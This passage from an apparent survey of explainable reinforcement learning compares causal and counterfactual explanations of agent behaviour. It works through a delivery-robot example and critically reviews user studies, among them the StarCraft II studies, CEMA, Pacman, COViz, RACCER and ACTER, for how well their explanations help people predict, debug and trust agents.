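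*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) makes a related point about decisions in general. One kind of counterfactual explanation identifies present features whose absence would change the decision, and another identifies absent features whose presence would change it. There may be no single explanation of the first kind that covers a whole class of decisions. The robot's decisions to charge have none, because it sometimes charges with a low battery and no warning, and sometimes with a full battery and a warning. They do have an explanation of the second kind, because the robot always goes when it has at least 5 units and no warning.

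Wang and colleagues' scores don't reflect either reason. At battery 4 with a warning, changing the battery by one unit or cancelling the warning doesn't change the action, so both variables score zero. The variant based on expected returns doesn't reflect them either, because the robot charges once and earns 8 points in each of these altered situations.

### Environment and policy again

The forward chain omits the warning because the warning has no effect on the battery, the trip or the reward, so a correct causal graph of the environment would have no arrow from it to any of them. This omission matters most when the battery is at 8, because the warning is then the only reason for charging. The chain still runs from charging to more battery to a delivery.

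The counterfactual trajectory leaves out the warning for the same reason, since going at once from battery 4 earns 9 points with or without a warning. So a causal and a counterfactual explanation both leave it out, while a counterfactual state can include it. The disagreement here is between explanations of the environment and explanations of the policy, and the causal and counterfactual families each contain both kinds.

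A causal graph could include the warning if the action were one of its variables, as in Wang and colleagues' graph. Zhang and colleagues also include the action in their prediction tests, but their global graph might still lack the arrow from the warning. The warning changes the action only when the battery is at 5 or more, and their standard rule requires an effect with the same sign in nearly all the estimates. Their suggested alternative, grouping the estimates by situation, should recover the arrow.

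The word "counterfactual" can obscure the difference between counterfactual trajectories and counterfactual states. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* introduces counterfactual explanations with the example of a walking robot that turned left because it would have fallen into a hole if it had gone straight. This example describes a counterfactual trajectory, but the paper's methods produce counterfactual states.

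A comparison of outcomes, like the one in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, does not necessarily explain a choice either. The reward gives nothing for spare charge, and the robot may give up a point at battery 4 only because it learned a poor threshold. A user who sees this might still infer that the robot values spare charge.

None of the four explanations shows why the threshold is 5. Trips may sometimes have used 5 units during training, in which case the policy was sensible then and is now out of date. Checking this would require examining the training rather than a single decision.

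In interviews reported in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of the data scientists said they came across conflicting explanations in their daily work, and they had no principled way of choosing between them. For the robot at battery 4, all four explanations are true, so there is no need to choose. An engineer deciding whether to change the policy needs the trajectory to see that something is wrong and the counterfactual state to see what to change.

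### What the robot never tried

Suppose now that the rules of the example are unknown, and the only information comes from records of this policy at work, without any storm warnings. Every recorded trip starts with at least 5 units of battery and succeeds, so the records contain no trips that start at 3 or 4 and no case of the robot getting stranded.

The records are consistent with a trip needing 4 units, 5 units or only 1. If a trip needs 5, then going at battery 4 would earn −21 points, and charging was right. The battery drops by 4 on every trip, so it is reasonable to guess that 4 units are enough, but that guess relies on knowledge of batteries that isn't in the records. For instance, the robot might shut down when its last unit runs out.

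Causal discovery works poorly on these records. The policy always does the same thing at a given battery level, so Yu and colleagues' rule would find no arrow from the action to delivery. It would find none from the battery level either, because every recorded trip succeeded, so the forward chain would disappear. This failure is worse than the missing arrow from workers to money, because that agent had built at least some extra workers.

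*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) describes a similar failure in MountainCar, where the variables in question determined each other exactly. All the state variables were correlated with an expert's actions, but they were mostly independent of those actions once the test took the past into account. A discovery algorithm would therefore have concluded that none of the variables caused the actions. The paper proposes using interventions to address this problem.

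Drawing the arrows by hand would restore the chain, but someone would still have to fit the equation for delivery to trips that all succeeded, and it would probably predict success at battery 3 as well. A simulator learned from the same records would have the same problem. Its counterfactual trajectory would give 9 points instead of −21 for going at battery 3, and a user would wrongly conclude that the robot should not have charged.

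Researchers who train agents on fixed records know this problem well. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) lists absent data as a source of "extrapolation error". *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that untried actions can receive unrealistically high predicted values because no data exist to correct them. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Instrumental Variables in Confounded Markov Decision Processes* (2022) gives the example of a state that the recorded policy never visits, so the data contain no information about its reward. A policy's value can still be known if the data cover everything that policy does. The robot's records are enough to show that its own policy earns 8 points from battery 4, but not that going at once would earn 9.

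Analysts sometimes leave out the situations that the data don't cover. *DOLCE* (2025) points out that this typically changes the question, since the result then applies to a different set of cases. If we put the storm warnings back, the records include both actions at battery 5 and above, because the robot charges during a warning and goes otherwise. They would show that charging loses a point there. At battery 3 or 4, the robot charges either way, so including the warnings doesn't help explain the decisions we wanted to explain.

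Another option is to report the uncertainty, as Lally and colleagues do with their bounds. They warn that a change of dose might prevent a bad outcome under the estimated probabilities but not under others that fit the data equally well. With no recorded trips from battery 4, the chance of success could be anywhere from 0 to 100%, and the expected return anywhere from −21 to 9. Those ranges are correct, but the user can't decide from them whether to lower the threshold.

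A counterfactual state avoids this problem as long as the policy is available, because finding the threshold requires only the policy's choices, not their consequences. Learning the consequences requires letting the robot set out with a low battery. Yu and colleagues added noise to their lander's policy when they collected data, and the same approach would work here. If the robot were at battery 4 in one step out of ten and tried the other action 5% of the time, it would make about five trips from battery 4 in 1,000 steps, and each would gain a point. Each such trip from battery 3 would lose 29 points and leave the robot stranded.

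## Do causal explanations help people understand an agent?

Working through explanations by hand, as with the delivery robot, can reveal what they leave out, but finding out whether people learn from them requires an experiment. Researchers have run such experiments on action influence models, distal explanations, CausalXRL and CEMA. The most useful experiments include task prediction. Ratings are weaker evidence because an explanation can satisfy people without teaching them anything.

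### The first StarCraft II study

Madumal and colleagues recruited 120 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and divided them evenly into four groups. Everyone watched clips of an agent playing StarCraft II, but the explanations differed:

- The first group had no explanations.
- The relevant-variables group read sentences naming a variable that the action was likely to increase, and saw a diagram of states and actions.
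- The causal group read answers from the action influence model, and saw the matching part of its causal graph.
- The detailed causal group had a version of the same model whose graph also included the game's smaller, individual actions.

Participants who received explanations could pick an action and ask "why?" or "why not?" as often as they liked. Everyone then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action in each. In four of the clips, the agent's behaviour followed a causal chain from the earlier explanations, but with different numbers. The other four required participants to combine several chains. A correct prediction earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1 and a wrong prediction earned nothing, so the maximum was 16.

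| Group | Average score (out of 16) | Correct predictions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 10.90 | 68 |
| Detailed causal | 10.20 | 63 |
| Relevant variables | 8.97 | 56 |
| No explanation | 8.53 | 53 |

The percentages come from a second analysis in which "I don't know" counted as zero. This change hardly affected the scores, because people gave that answer only about six times in 960.

The causal group did significantly better than the group with no explanations (p = 0.006) and the relevant-variables group (p = 0.034). The paper's text swaps these p-values, but its table and the second analysis agree with the order given here. Compared with the group with no explanations, the causal group made about 1.2 more correct predictions out of eight. The published interval for this difference is 0.5 to 4.3 points, so the true benefit could be anywhere from a quarter of a prediction to about two predictions.

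The relevant-variables explanations were a weak point of comparison. People who read them predicted little better than people who saw only the clips (p = 0.93), and rated them lower on average than the clips-only group rated the clips. The group given detailed causal explanations did not differ significantly from any other group, so we can't tell from this study whether the extra detail helped or hurt.

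Participants also rated the explanations on a five-point scale. The causal explanations scored 0.7 to 1.0 points higher than the relevant-variables ones for being complete, satisfying and sufficiently detailed, and all three differences were significant. But although the causal group predicted the agent better, their ratings of whether the explanation helped them understand were not significantly higher than any other group's.

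Trust did not differ significantly either. Madumal and colleagues suggest that building trust may take more interaction, or that their agent wasn't a trustworthy player. If the agent wasn't trustworthy, better explanations shouldn't have raised trust.

It's unclear whether participants learned about the agent or about the game. The arrows in the causal graph roughly follow the order in which any player has to build things. Participants rated their experience with StarCraft II at only 2.0 out of 5 on average, so many of them may have needed this information. Giving the group without explanations a short guide to the rules would have distinguished between these possibilities. Madumal and colleagues found no significant correlation between experience and score, which suggests that knowing the game was not enough. But their version of the game was so simplified that experience with the full game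 may not have helped much.

### How people explain agents in their own words

In *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the same researchers tested distal explanations, which add a later action that the present one enables. They based the idea on the 240 explanations of StarCraft II play mentioned earlier, which 30 participants wrote. Ten participants had first watched the agents without explanations, ten had received explanations based on states and actions, and ten had received causal ones. Each person then watched eight new situations and typed an explanation of the agent's behaviour in each.

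The researchers labelled the ideas in each answer. Causal language appeared in all three groups, so people did not simply copy it from the explanations they had read.

Participants may have referred to future actions so often partly because they had to predict the agent's next action on the same page, just before writing their explanation. Some of the published examples read like reasons for a prediction, such as one person's comment that the army was in good health and would most likely continue to attack. People who had only been asked why the agent did something might have mentioned the future less often. The paper's introduction also overstates the finding by describing the explanations as referring "predominantly" to a future action, which was only the third most common element.

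### Distal explanations in three scenarios

The main study had 90 participants and three scenarios built with StarCraft II:

- In the adversarial scenario, the agent builds a base and attacks the enemy, as in the first study.
- In the rescue scenario, it uses an aircraft to find a missing unit and bring it home.
- In the collaborative scenario, the agent and the participant each control part of the map and have to build a series of structures that leads to an elite unit.

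Every participant took part in all three scenarios, with no explanations in one, causal explanations in another and distal explanations in the third. The combinations varied, so 30 people saw each type of explanation in each scenario. Participants made four predictions per scenario, choosing between three actions and "I don't know". In the collaborative scenario, they chose their own next action instead of predicting the agent's.

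| Scenario | No explanation (% correct) | Causal (% correct) | Distal (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 38 | 53 | 60 |
| Rescue | 62 | 71 | 80 |
| Collaborative | 46 | 50 | 81 |

(For causal explanations in the adversarial scenario, the paper gives both 53% and 50%, but only 53% fits its test statistics.)

Distal explanations beat no explanation in all three scenarios. They beat causal explanations significantly only in the collaborative one, by 81% to 50%.

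In the adversarial scenario, whether plain causal explanations significantly beat no explanation depends on the statistical test. A comparison of the percentages finds a significant difference (p = 0.019), but it treats each person's four answers as if they came from four different people. A t-test on people's scores gives p = 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. Neither test finds a significant difference in the other two scenarios.

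This weakens the case that causal explanations help in general, but it doesn't contradict the first study. In the adversarial scenario, which is the same kind of game as in the first study, causal explanations again raised accuracy by 15 percentage points. The difference was harder to detect this time because the second study had fewer answers per condition. The advantage was only 9 points in the rescue scenario and 4 in the collaborative one. The best estimate is a moderate benefit in one simplified game and a smaller, uncertain one elsewhere.

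The researchers say they don't know why distal explanations did so well in the collaborative scenario. One possible reason is that the task depends on building things in the right order, so the later action in a distal explanation may be most of what a partner needs to know to choose a useful next step.

That would help someone working with the agent, but it might have little to do with causes. The later action is a neural network's prediction, so a plain forecast, such as "the agent will probably attack next", might have helped just as much. No group in the study received such forecasts.

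People's ratings followed a similar pattern. In the collaborative scenario, distal explanations received the highest possible rating 40–42% of the time on each of the four measures of quality, compared with 18–23% for causal explanations. In the rescue scenario, none of the four differences was significant. In the adversarial scenario, only the rating for sufficient detail differed significantly, at 56% compared with 40%.

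### Eight experts and a causal graph

The study of CausalXRL is much smaller. Zhang and colleagues recruited eight people who had each played strategy games for more than seven years. After learning the rules of MicroRTS and the basics of causality, the players watched a recorded game and wrote down the causal links they noticed. They then compared their links with the global graph. The paper doesn't report how well the two matched.

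Next, the experts answered multiple-choice questions about what would happen in a given situation, once with the local causal graph and once without it. They got all eight answers right with the graph and four of eight right without it.

Zhang and colleagues call the evidence exploratory, which is a fair description of the results. Judging by the totals, each expert probably answered one question in each condition. If so, four experts were right both times, and the other four were right only with the graph. If the graph made no difference, a result this one-sided in either direction would occur by chance one time in eight.

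The two conditions also differed in what the experts could see besides the graph. Without the graph, they could look back at earlier moments in the game and inspect SHAP values, a form of Shapley value. With it, they couldn't look back. (The paper's appendix mentions only the earlier moments, not the SHAP values.) This could have favoured either condition, since earlier moments may contain useful clues or give the experts more to search through.

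One of the two published example questions is which type of friendly unit would be affected first if the enemy made more Heavy units. Someone with the graph only has to find the arrow leading out of the enemy's Heavy units. A correct answer shows that the person can read the graph, but it is little evidence of whether they could predict the agent without it. The other example is a better test because the person has to choose the agent's plan from eight options, such as building barracks and then Ranged units.

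On a five-point scale, the experts gave the local graph an average of 4.63 for helping them understand the agent and 4.38 for including enough information. The global graph scored 4.50 and 3.75. One expert said that users might miss the direction of the effects, which the global graph doesn't show. The researchers published no ratings of the SHAP values for comparison.

The same expert needed help with the feedback loop between Ranged and Heavy units. The two arrows looked contradictory at first, and the expert accepted the trade-off only after an explanation from the experimenter and a comparison of the arrows' strengths. The loop disappears under the stricter 99% rule, so the expert needed help to become confident about one of the less certain parts of the graph. If an experienced player needed this help after a lesson on causality and a quiz, less experienced users probably would too.

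### Ratings of a self-driving car's explanations

CEMA explains why a simulated self-driving car changes lanes or turns without stopping. In *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2023) compared its explanations with ones written by people. They asked 54 people to watch short driving clips and explain the car's behaviour. They kept 100 of the best explanations, 25 for each of four scenes, and added five from CEMA for each scene. Another 200 people each saw two scenes and rated ten explanations per scene.

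On average, people rated CEMA's explanations about 0.2 points higher than human-written ones on a five-point scale. The difference was significant only when the researchers did not mark which explanations came from CEMA. Matching good human explanations is an achievement for sentences generated from a template. However, the raters had seen only the clips, so they could judge whether an explanation sounded plausible, but not whether it was correct. A test of accuracy could have shown an advantage for CEMA, which uses simulations from the car's own planner, while the human writers had to guess the car's reasons from a video.

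The study also measured trust. Half of the participants rated their agreement with nine statements about self-driving cars before reading any explanations, and the other half did so afterwards. Average agreement was 0.11 points higher in the second group, a small but significant difference. The largest increase, from 3.10 to 3.33, was for the statement that self-driving cars make predictable decisions. Participants didn't have to predict any decisions, so it's unknown whether the explanations made them better at it.

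This increase can't be credited to CEMA alone, because everyone read a mixture of its explanations and human ones. Gyevnar and colleagues suggest that CEMA may be better at improving trust, since people who rated its explanations highly also trusted the cars more. But people who already trust self-driving cars may rate the explanations more generously. A group that read only human explanations would have helped settle this.

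Newer studies also report preferences. In two user studies, Nashed and colleagues found that people strongly preferred their explanations, which use the formal definition of actual cause, to those of other recent systems. Preference matters for whether people will use a tool, but it is a poor substitute for a test of understanding. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation* (2025) therefore calls for tests based on what people do with an explanation, such as finding a fault in an agent or working with it. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) tests whether people can tell what goal an agent is pursuing, and notes that few studies have compared explanation methods for debugging.

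*Explain Decisions, Not Just Predictions!* (Heinrich, Keshavarzi and Arslan, 2026) compared causal explanations with descriptive and generative ones. People rated the explanations' usefulness differently for predicting an agent than for understanding it. A computational check also found problems with how faithfully the causal explanations represented the agent. Usefulness for prediction, usefulness for understanding, and faithfulness therefore need to be measured separately.

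### Is it the causes that help?

In each of these comparisons, the causal explanations differed from the alternative in several ways at once:

| Comparison | Differences other than causal content |
|---|---|
| Action influence model and no explanation | A diagram, named goals and more to read |
| Action influence model and relevant variables | A different diagram and named goals |
| Distal and plain causal explanations | A later action and a threshold value |
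| CausalXRL and SHAP values | A diagram, but no access to earlier moments |
| CEMA and human explanations | Information from the car's planner |

The comparison with relevant-variable explanations comes closest to isolating the effect of the causal chain. Those explanations already describe what an action is likely to increase, so the action influence model adds the rest of the chain and the goal. Both groups also saw a diagram, so the difference can't come from having one, although it might come from what the diagrams contained.

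The goals probably did little to improve the predictions. Every action in the StarCraft II graph leads to the same goals, so mentioning them doesn't help anyone work out which action comes next. The goals may have improved the ratings more.

*People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up to the CEMA study, analysed 986 explanations that people had written for 14 driving scenes. Another 382 people rated how satisfying, complete and detailed each explanation was, and how much it referred to the car's goals, desires or intentions. References to goals were the best predictor of rated quality and trust. It made no difference whether the writers had been told that the car was self-driving.

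Longer explanations also received higher ratings, as did those that mentioned more causes. A method could therefore improve its ratings by producing longer sentences or mentioning a purpose, without telling people anything new about how the agent decides. This matters for the StarCraft II ratings, because the causal explanations named goals and the relevant-variables explanations did not. It matters less for CEMA, because the human explanations it was compared with could also mention goals.

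The follow-up is also the only one of these studies to compare human-written causal and counterfactual explanations. The researchers asked the writers why the car acted as it did to reach its goal, how the situation influenced it, and what changes would have made it act differently. Answers to the last, counterfactual question received lower ratings than the others, even though they were the longest on average, at about 25 words. The difference in ratings was statistically significant but small.

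The instructions put the counterfactual answers at a disadvantage. The first two instructions asked for explanations of the car's behaviour and the third asked for changes to the scene, but raters judged every answer on how well it explained why the car had behaved as it did. Also, 73% of the 986 explanations combined at least two types of reasoning, so the ratings don't compare pure examples of each type. The researchers chose the third instruction partly because it discourages people from mentioning goals. A counterfactual about consequences, such as "if the car had not stopped, it would have hit the pedestrians", implies a purpose and might have been rated higher.

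The published comparisons for the action influence model, distal explanations, CausalXRL and CEMA include no separate counterfactual method, but their causal explanations also contained counterfactuals. In both StarCraft II studies, people could ask "why not?", and the answers contrasted the agent's action with an alternative. The distal explanations also included a value from a changed state. Neither study reports separately how much people learned from "why?" and "why not?" questions, so some of the benefit attributed to causal explanations may have come from the counterfactuals.

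## Do counterfactual explanations help people, and do they beat causal ones?

Most studies of counterfactual explanations for trained agents test people on something other than predicting the agent's next action, which was the main test in the StarCraft II studies. Olson and colleagues asked people to find a flawed agent instead of predicting actions, because Anderson and colleagues had found prediction so hard in some games that people sometimes did worse than guessing. Other researchers asked people what an agent was trying to achieve, or why a run had failed. Scores on these tasks can't be compared with the 68% of predictions that people got right after reading causal explanations, so only an experiment that includes both kinds of explanation can show which is better.

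### Finding out what is wrong

Olson and colleagues showed people two agents that played Space Invaders, a normal one and a flawed one that could not see its own ship. They chose this flaw because people could not spot it by watching, and the flawed agent scored about as well as the normal one. Sixty people without expertise in machine learning played the game for five minutes, watched a video of each agent, and said which one they thought was malfunctioning. They then studied 20 explanations, each with the original image, a second image meant to show a situation in which the agent would act differently, and a picture highlighting the differences. The second image was generated for half of the participants, while the rest saw the most similar recorded frame in which the agent had acted differently.

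| Images | Found the flawed agent before (%) | Found the flawed agent after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Generated | 57 | 90 |
| Recorded | 63 | 47 |

With generated images, ten more people out of 30 gave the right answer, which is unlikely to be chance. Nobody in this group could name the specific flaw beforehand, and 60% could afterwards. With recorded frames, the number of right answers fell from 19 to 14, which could easily be chance. (One passage in the paper says that both kinds of image helped significantly, but its own table contradicts this.)

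No group repeated the task without counterfactuals. Before giving their final answer, participants saw a chart of their own earlier judgements about which objects each agent paid attention to, and some said the chart influenced them most. But the group with recorded frames saw the same kind of chart and did not improve, so the chart alone can't explain the gain. The recorded frames were perfectly realistic, but they often differed from the original in many ways, and in some the ship was in a different position, which hid the flaw.

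Huber and colleagues later found that only 17–18% of the generated images made these two agents choose the intended action. People still learned something true from the images, even though most were wrong as counterfactuals. The clue was that the ship never moved, and people could use it without learning when the agent would act differently.

Singh and colleagues tested a different kind of fault, in the kitchen where their agent makes coffee. Seventy people watched videos of four failed attempts and saw four snapshots from each. For 37 of these people, each snapshot came with a generated image of what the agent would have needed to see to choose the right action. Everyone had to pick the object involved and what had happened to it from 16 possible combinations.

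| What the researchers changed | Correct with generated images (%) | Correct without (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Removed an object that wasn't needed | 27 | 3 |
| Moved a needed object | 86 | 33 |
| Blocked a needed object | 62 | 27 |
| Removed a needed object | 84 | 42 |
| All four | 65 | 27 |

All the differences are statistically significant, and the overall gain is 38 percentage points. However, the generated images in effect showed the undisturbed kitchen, and the other group had no such picture to compare with the snapshots. An ordinary photograph taken before the change might have helped just as much. The study also did not test whether people could use the images to control what the agent does.

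### Learning what an agent wants

Huber and colleagues trained three Pacman agents with different rewards. One earned most by eating blue ghosts, one earned points only for power pills, and one earned a little for every step it survived. Participants saw five game situations for each agent, along with its action, and picked the object that mattered most to its strategy. One group saw only this, a second also saw images from Olson and colleagues' method, and a third also saw images from GANterfactual-RL.

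The group without counterfactuals averaged 0.80 out of 3 points, the group with the older images 1.18, and the group with the newer images 1.65. The group with the newer images scored significantly higher than the group without counterfactuals (p = 0.001) and the group with the older images (p = 0.038).

Huber and colleagues conclude that the older images helped too, but their test doesn't establish this. They had expected those images to mislead people and tested only for harm. Testing for a benefit would have given a p-value of about 0.05, which is borderline.

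The researchers recruited 30 people for each group, then excluded seven from the group with the newest images, two from the group with the older ones and none from the control group. One reason for exclusion was not looking at any of the counterfactuals, which could not apply to the control group because it had none. The 23 people left in the newest-image group, which did best, may therefore have been more careful than the 30 controls.

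In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, Amitai and colleagues asked a similar question about three simulated drivers. The drivers' rewards gave different weights to speed, changing lanes and staying in the right-hand lane, and participants had to say which of two of these factors had more weight in a driver's reward. The explanations were COViz's paired trajectories, bars showing the parts of the expected reward, or both together. In the first study, 115 people each saw one of these three types. In the second, 49 people each saw all three.

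| What people saw | Correct in the first study (%) | Correct in the second study (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Driving scenes only | 31 | not tested |
| COViz | 42 | 40 |
| Reward bars | 45 | 48 |
| COViz and reward bars | 64 | 63 |

The combination did significantly better than every other condition in both studies. Participants in the second study always saw it last, so practice may have helped, but that can't explain the first study's result. COViz alone did not differ significantly from the reward bars. The paper calls COViz beneficial by itself, but reports no test comparing it with the driving scenes alone.

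It's also unclear whether people who saw only COViz did better than chance. If each question had two possible answers, as the published example suggests, guessing would score 50% and only people who saw the combination would have done better. Amitai and colleagues say both methods beat chance, so there may have been more than two answers. The safest reading is that seeing two courses of events helps when people also know what the agent expected to gain from each.

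Only the RACCER study, of these, used task prediction. Gajcin and Dusparic showed people two agents that hunt a dragon on a small grid. For each agent, participants studied ten situations with counterfactual states and then predicted its action in ten new ones. The 63 people who saw RACCER's counterfactuals were right 76.2% of the time, compared with 70.9% for the 58 who saw GANterfactual-RL's. The difference is significant (p = 0.019) but is only about one more correct answer out of 20.

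The study had no group without explanations, so we can't tell how much either method helped. It's also uncertain what caused the difference between them. RACCER's counterfactuals are easier to reach, which is what the comparison was meant to test, but unlike GANterfactual-RL's, they are also always valid. The researchers removed unrealistic states before the study but don't mention removing invalid ones, so people may have predicted better with RACCER because they saw fewer false examples.

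### Using what they learned

Understanding an agent better did not help people choose between agents. Huber and colleagues asked participants which Pacman agent should play for them if they wanted more points or a longer game, and found no significant differences between the groups. They suggest that the choice requires skill at Pacman as well as knowledge of the agent. For example, an aggressive agent can score more by eating blue ghosts, but people often assume that the agent that survives longest will score most.

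Lack of skill is a less likely reason in the RACCER study. One dragon hunter preferred cheap routes and the other preferred fast ones, and Gajcin and Dusparic asked people directly which agent they would choose to save costs and which to save time. People who had seen RACCER's counterfactuals chose correctly 53% of the time, compared with 59% for those who had seen GANterfactual-RL's. The difference is not significant, and guessing would score 50%.

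The study of *ACTER* gave a clearer null result. Sixty people studied ten car crashes with explanations. For half of them, the explanations named the responsible action and gave an alternative that would have prevented the crash. The others learned only which action was responsible. Both groups then looked at new crashes without explanations and had to identify the action that should have been different and say what the car should have done instead.

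Both groups identified the right action about 42% of the time. With 30 people per group and nine usable questions, the published percentages correspond to 115 and 114 correct answers out of 270. The group that had seen the alternatives chose a successful correction 17.0% of the time, compared with 18.5% for the other group. Seeing ten examples of how to avoid a crash therefore did not measurably help people work out how to avoid another. The researchers suspect that the task was too complex, because people had to connect several states and actions with an outcome.

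In these studies, counterfactuals helped most when one visible feature gave the answer, such as a ship that never moved or an object missing from a kitchen, and least when people had to apply what they had learned to a new sequence of events. The studies differ too much to prove this pattern.

### Satisfaction, trust and confidence

How people rated the explanations often did not match how well they performed. The table compares each study's main result with its ratings.

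| Comparison | Performance | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Pacman images and none | Better at naming strategies | Lower | No ratings |
| COViz with reward bars and driving scenes only | Better | No significant difference | No ratings |
| RACCER and GANterfactual-RL | Slightly better at prediction | No test published | No significant difference |
| Crash explanations with and without an alternative | No difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |
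| Generated kitchen images and none | Better | Higher | Higher |

In Huber and colleagues' study, the people who saw the new images understood the agents best but were less satisfied than people who saw no explanations. The paper reports only that they were not more satisfied, but it used a one-sided test, and the p-value of 0.996 means that a test in the other direction would have given about 0.004. Some participants complained about visual flaws in the generated images.

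The COViz studies found a similar mismatch between what participants preferred and how well they did. In the first study, satisfaction was highest among people who saw only the driving scenes, at 5.4 out of 7, although they gave the fewest correct answers. The differences in satisfaction were not significant. In the second study, 57% of participants ranked COViz first and 53% ranked the combination last, even though participants did best with it. One participant found it too confusing.

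The opposite mismatch, where people value explanations that don't improve their performance, is more worrying. In the *ACTER* study, people who saw alternative actions were significantly more confident that they understood the agent, and rated the explanations as more useful, detailed and actionable, but they did no better than the other group. In the Space Invaders study, all 60 participants said they found the explanations useful, including the 30 whose results did not improve.

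Singh and colleagues found that their generated images raised satisfaction and trust as well as accuracy. People also reported less mental effort and took no longer to do the task.

Research on AI systems that make single decisions has also found mismatches in both directions. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) cites an experiment by Wang and Yin in which counterfactuals improved people's predictions but did not reliably improve their confidence. It also cites an experiment in which counterfactuals increased satisfaction and trust without significantly improving predictions.

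### Causal and counterfactual sentences side by side

Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, compared counterfactual and causal explanations directly. They invented an app that predicts whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. It uses a standard formula with five inputs: the number of units drunk, the person's weight and sex, how long they have been drinking, and whether their stomach is full.

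The 127 participants each judged 40 cases and received feedback after each one. For 43 participants, the feedback included a causal sentence, such as that John was over the limit because he drank 4 units. Another 41 read a counterfactual, such as that John would have been under the limit with 3 units instead of 4. The remaining 43 read only that he was over the limit. Everyone then judged 40 new cases without feedback.

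| Explanation | Correct over both phases (%) | Satisfaction score | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6 | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4 | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Outcome only | 59.0 | 25.9 | 23.1 |

Counterfactuals improved accuracy compared with the outcome alone (p = 0.003). They did not significantly beat causal sentences (p = 0.245), and the gap was less than two cases out of 80. Causal sentences did not significantly beat the outcome alone either. People were clearly more satisfied with counterfactuals than with causal sentences and trusted the app more after reading them, but neither kind of explanation differed significantly from the outcome alone on these ratings.

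The counterfactual sentences also contained more information than the causal ones. Someone who reads that 3 units would have been fine learns the correct answer for a second case, with the same person and a different amount of alcohol. The causal sentence adds only which input to look at. Over 40 cases, the counterfactual group therefore received about twice as many worked examples as the causal group. Surprisingly, they did not do much better despite this advantage. Warren and colleagues suggest that people may have disliked the causal sentences because they contained no new information.

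*How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions* (Celar and Byrne, 2023) used a similar design in four experiments, with a familiar and an unfamiliar topic. Participants rated how helpful each explanation was, then tried to predict the AI's decisions in new cases. *ACTER* cites this work as evidence that counterfactuals can give people false confidence when they predict outcomes, and interprets its own result as the same effect in reinforcement learning.

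### Preferences in a smart building

The other direct comparison, *From Facts to Foils* (Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang, 2025), showed 17 people six puzzling scenes in a smart home or office, such as a speaker that was unexpectedly on. The building follows fixed rules, such as turning on a lamp after 5 p.m., and does not learn. For each scene, participants ranked a causal explanation, a counterfactual one and no explanation by preference. The study did not measure whether the explanations helped them understand the building better.

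Neither kind of explanation did better overall. People ranked causal explanations first slightly more often than counterfactual ones, but also last more often. They rated the language of causal explanations much clearer, at 4.2 out of 5 compared with 2.9. They rated the content of counterfactual explanations slightly more useful, at 3.65 compared with 3.53, but that difference adds up to only two points across all 17 people.

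The preferences varied with the situation:

- People under time pressure preferred causal explanations.
- People who wanted to change what the building was doing preferred counterfactuals, especially when the counterfactual suggested something they could do.
- People who had said at the start that they liked short explanations or solutions tended to choose counterfactuals. Those who liked longer explanations or reasons tended to choose causal ones.

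The preference for causal explanations under time pressure fits older psychological findings. Warren and colleagues cite eye-tracking research in which people looked at one picture when they heard a causal statement but at several when they heard a counterfactual. A counterfactual requires the listener to keep both the real situation and the alternative in mind, which may take more effort.

However, different influences are hard to separate with only six scenes. Trapp and colleagues say causal explanations did especially well in the first two scenes. If everyone saw the scenes in the same order, people may have needed time to get used to the more awkward counterfactual sentences. The paper reports no significance tests.

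The two explanations of a scene also often contained different facts. In one scene, the causal explanation was that the speaker was off "because no rule was executed", which gives the user almost no information. The counterfactual explanation was that the speaker would have been on if no meeting had been taking place. People who preferred the counterfactual may have done so because it mentioned the meeting, rather than because it was counterfactual.

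In scene 2, the two explanations differed only in wording. The causal explanation was that a door was locked because it was before 8:30, and the counterfactual was that it would have been open if it had not been before 8:30. In scene 5, the counterfactual gave a way to turn off the air conditioning, which was to open a door and a window. The paper's text describes these scenes the other way round, with equivalent explanations in scene 5 and a way to change things in scene 2, but the published explanations don't match that description. Scene 2 is one of the two early scenes where causal explanations did well, so people may prefer causal wording when the content is the same. That would fit their ratings of the language, but one scene is not enough to settle it.

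### How far do these results apply to agents?

The causal explanations in these experiments are very different from the causal chains in earlier sections. "John was over the limit because he drank 4 units" explains a decision by one of its inputs. The equivalent for the delivery robot would be that it charged because its battery was at 4. An explanation using a forward chain would instead be that charging leads to more battery and then a delivery. Warren and colleagues therefore compared two ways of describing what a decision depends on, and their results provide little evidence about explanations of what an action achieves.

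Their ratings may not carry over to other studies either. People rated bare "because" sentences low, but participants in the first StarCraft II study rated causal explanations that named the agent's goals higher than simple descriptions of an action's effect. In the study of human-written explanations for self-driving cars, people rated the counterfactual answers lowest. Preferences seem to depend heavily on what each explanation contains.

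The cases in the alcohol app were also separate, and a person's weight did not depend on an earlier decision. An agent's action, however, changes the situations it meets later, so a user may have to follow several steps to see why the action mattered. People found this kind of reasoning hard in the study of car crashes.

Another difference is that every counterfactual about the app was true, because the researchers could calculate it from the formula. The smart building's explanations likewise came directly from its rules. Explanations of trained agents are less reliable. Generated images often fail to produce the intended action, and a learned causal graph can contain false arrows or miss real ones. If counterfactual or causal explanations have only a small advantage when all of them are correct, errors could easily remove or reverse it.

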